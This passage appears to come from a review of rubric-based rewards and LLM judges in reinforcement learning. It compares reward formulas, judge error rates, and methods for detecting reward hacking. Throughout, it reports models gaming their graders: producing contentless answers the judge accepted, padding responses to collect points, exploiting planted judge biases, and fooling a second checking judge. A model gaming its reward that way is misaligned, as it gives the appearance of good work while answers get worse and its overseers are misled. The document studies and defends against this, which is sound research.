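All of those experiments used questions with short answers. Chen and colleagues compared rewards on 100,000 open-ended questions from Dr. SCI, using the small model Qwen3-4B as the judge. Each run began from the same fine-tuned model. The table gives each run's scores on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice, and on GPQA-general, their open-ended version of the same questions.

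| Reward | GPQA Diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Yes-or-no verdict from the judge | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Weighted rubric | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Weighted rubric plus a check of the final answer | 50.8 | 23.6 |

Training on yes-or-no verdicts made the model worse. In an early experiment, the judge accepted answers with no content, and the model collapsed during its first pass through the data. Chen and colleagues then told the judge to check that each answer was complete and meaningful, but its verdicts were still unreliable. It rejected a good answer that lacked only secondary details and accepted an answer that gave only one of the four possible conditions in the reference.

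The plain rubric, which follows *Rubrics as Rewards*, helped a little, but it also encouraged the model to write more to collect points. Within 100 training steps, the average response was longer than 8,192 tokens. Training on rule-checked questions produced responses of about 6,300 tokens and better results on both tests than the plain rubric did.

The most successful of the three rewards adds a separate verdict on the final answer:

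R = (w_ans·j_ans + Σ w·j) / (w_ans + Σ w)

Here j_ans is 1 if the final answer agrees with the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and w_ans is the weight of that verdict. The sums cover the rubric's criteria, as before.

Under the formula, a response with a wrong final answer can score higher than one with the right answer, even though Chen and colleagues say that meeting some of the criteria can't compensate for a wrong answer. If the answer has a weight of 10 and the criteria have a total weight of 14, a response that meets every criterion but gets the answer wrong earns 14/24, or 0.58, while one that gets the answer right but meets none of the criteria earns 10/24, or 0.42.

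With the weights used in the experiments, the other criteria can make up for a wrong final answer to an even greater extent. The final answer has a weight of 4, an essential criterion 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. The archosaur question has 14 criteria besides the final answer, with a total weight of 11. If the judge counts a pitfall as met when the response avoids it, a response with a wrong final answer can score up to 11/15, or 0.73, while one that gets only the final answer right scores 4/15, or 0.27. The final answer would need a weight of more than 11 to ensure that getting it right always scores higher than getting it wrong.

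Chen and colleagues also mention an optional rule under which only responses with a correct final answer generally score above 0.5. Even under this rule, a response with a wrong answer could score 0.5 and beat one that gives the right answer and little else. But a response with a wrong answer will often fail several criteria too, so the extra verdict still pushes the model towards correct answers, though less strictly than the paper suggests.

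The paper also appears to report two different GPQA-general scores for the same starting model, 16.3 in one table and 24.6 in another. Both tables give the model 47.5 on GPQA Diamond. If the starting score was 24.6, training with the best of the three rewards lowered it by a point.

The two tables also differ on the model trained on rule-checked questions, so a single typing error probably isn't the cause. The model's GPQA Diamond score is 52.4 in both, but one table implies a GPQA-general score of 30.4 and the other gives 20.8. The tables may have used different grading settings for the open-ended test. If so, the ranking of the rewards could still be right, but the size of the improvement on open-ended questions is uncertain. The 2.1-point difference between the two rubric rewards on GPQA Diamond could also be due to chance.

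### How models exploit rubrics

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models also graded the responses, but its grades didn't affect training.

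On science responses from before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly refused it on 4.4%. The strong judge's figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. These are shares of all verdicts, so they can't be used directly in the formula for J. The weak judge's false-positive rate counts only the criteria the response failed to meet, so it must be higher than 19.8%.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria the judge had just started to credit were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed below 30% in both subjects and didn't rise.

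Random changes in a noisy judge's verdicts could account for part of the increase, because they make up a larger share of the new credits once a model stops improving. But they wouldn't explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising sharply while the panel's levelled off.

The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It credited responses that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, treated a point as stated when the response only implied it, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. Splitting up criteria with several requirements should help with the first kind.

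However, using a strong judge didn't make up for a faulty rubric. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's response 85.8% of the time when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's response 78.4% of the time. It rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, while less than 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. The damage was smaller in science, where the trained model still won 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric. Models judged all of these comparisons, and they are less reliable when they judge facts without a reference.

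*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a missed essential point with easy ones. After training with medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria from physicians, about whether the response made the right decision and stated it clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

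The study then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria combined. In one version, related criteria counted only if the response met all of them. If the sandbar rubric grouped its criteria for the sediment and the slow water this way, a response that omits only the river's sediment would also lose the points for the slow water, and would score 0.29 (4/14) instead of 0.64.

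This change raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, and having the judge rate the response once against the whole list raised it to 36.7. Making the responses 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone wasn't the problem. Every version trained on a rubric reward scored far below the untrained model's 54.1, except when a strong penalty kept it so close to the untrained model that it didn't learn much.

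In science, regrouping the criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. Rewriting each group as one broader requirement, with a stated condition for failing it, recovered 7.5 points. Whether training made the science answers worse depends on the judge. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answers in about 1% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in about 90%.

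### Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Reward hacking raises the training reward, so a developer who watches only the reward will think training is going well. A common test for hacking is to have a second verifier regrade some responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a large gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of hacking. To make hacking harder, it also varies the rubric by leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

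The second judge may have the same weaknesses as the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained with a reasoning judge learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to check it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write responses, and calculated how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric visible, should rise as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the relative likelihood peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

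Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to detect when a model began to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model began exploiting six of the eight biases after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. An AI agent that examined the training records without knowing the biases flagged all six cases.

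### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey finds that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on 500 MATH problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so tolerance of random errors varies between models.

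False positives that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. With one judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same contentless text. In another experiment, only 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed. A single successful run, such as the one with xVerify, is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

Models don't always learn to exploit false positives, even when these follow a pattern. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to write programs and graded the programs with tests that missed some bugs. The rewards were too high, but the share of undeserved reward didn't grow and accuracy on new problems didn't suffer. The harm from wrong reference answers can be gradual. When researchers replaced 10% of the references with a model's own mistakes, accuracy in mathematics fell by 1.5 points, and when they replaced all of them, it fell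 by 9.8 points.

A model trained entirely on wrong references lost surprisingly little, perhaps partly because some models improve in training almost regardless of the reward. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the simple theory predicts no improvement.

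Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that training strengthened the model's existing, useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

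This affects much of the evidence about verifiers, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use a Qwen model, and most use mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues also used Qwen models in their experiments on open-ended science.
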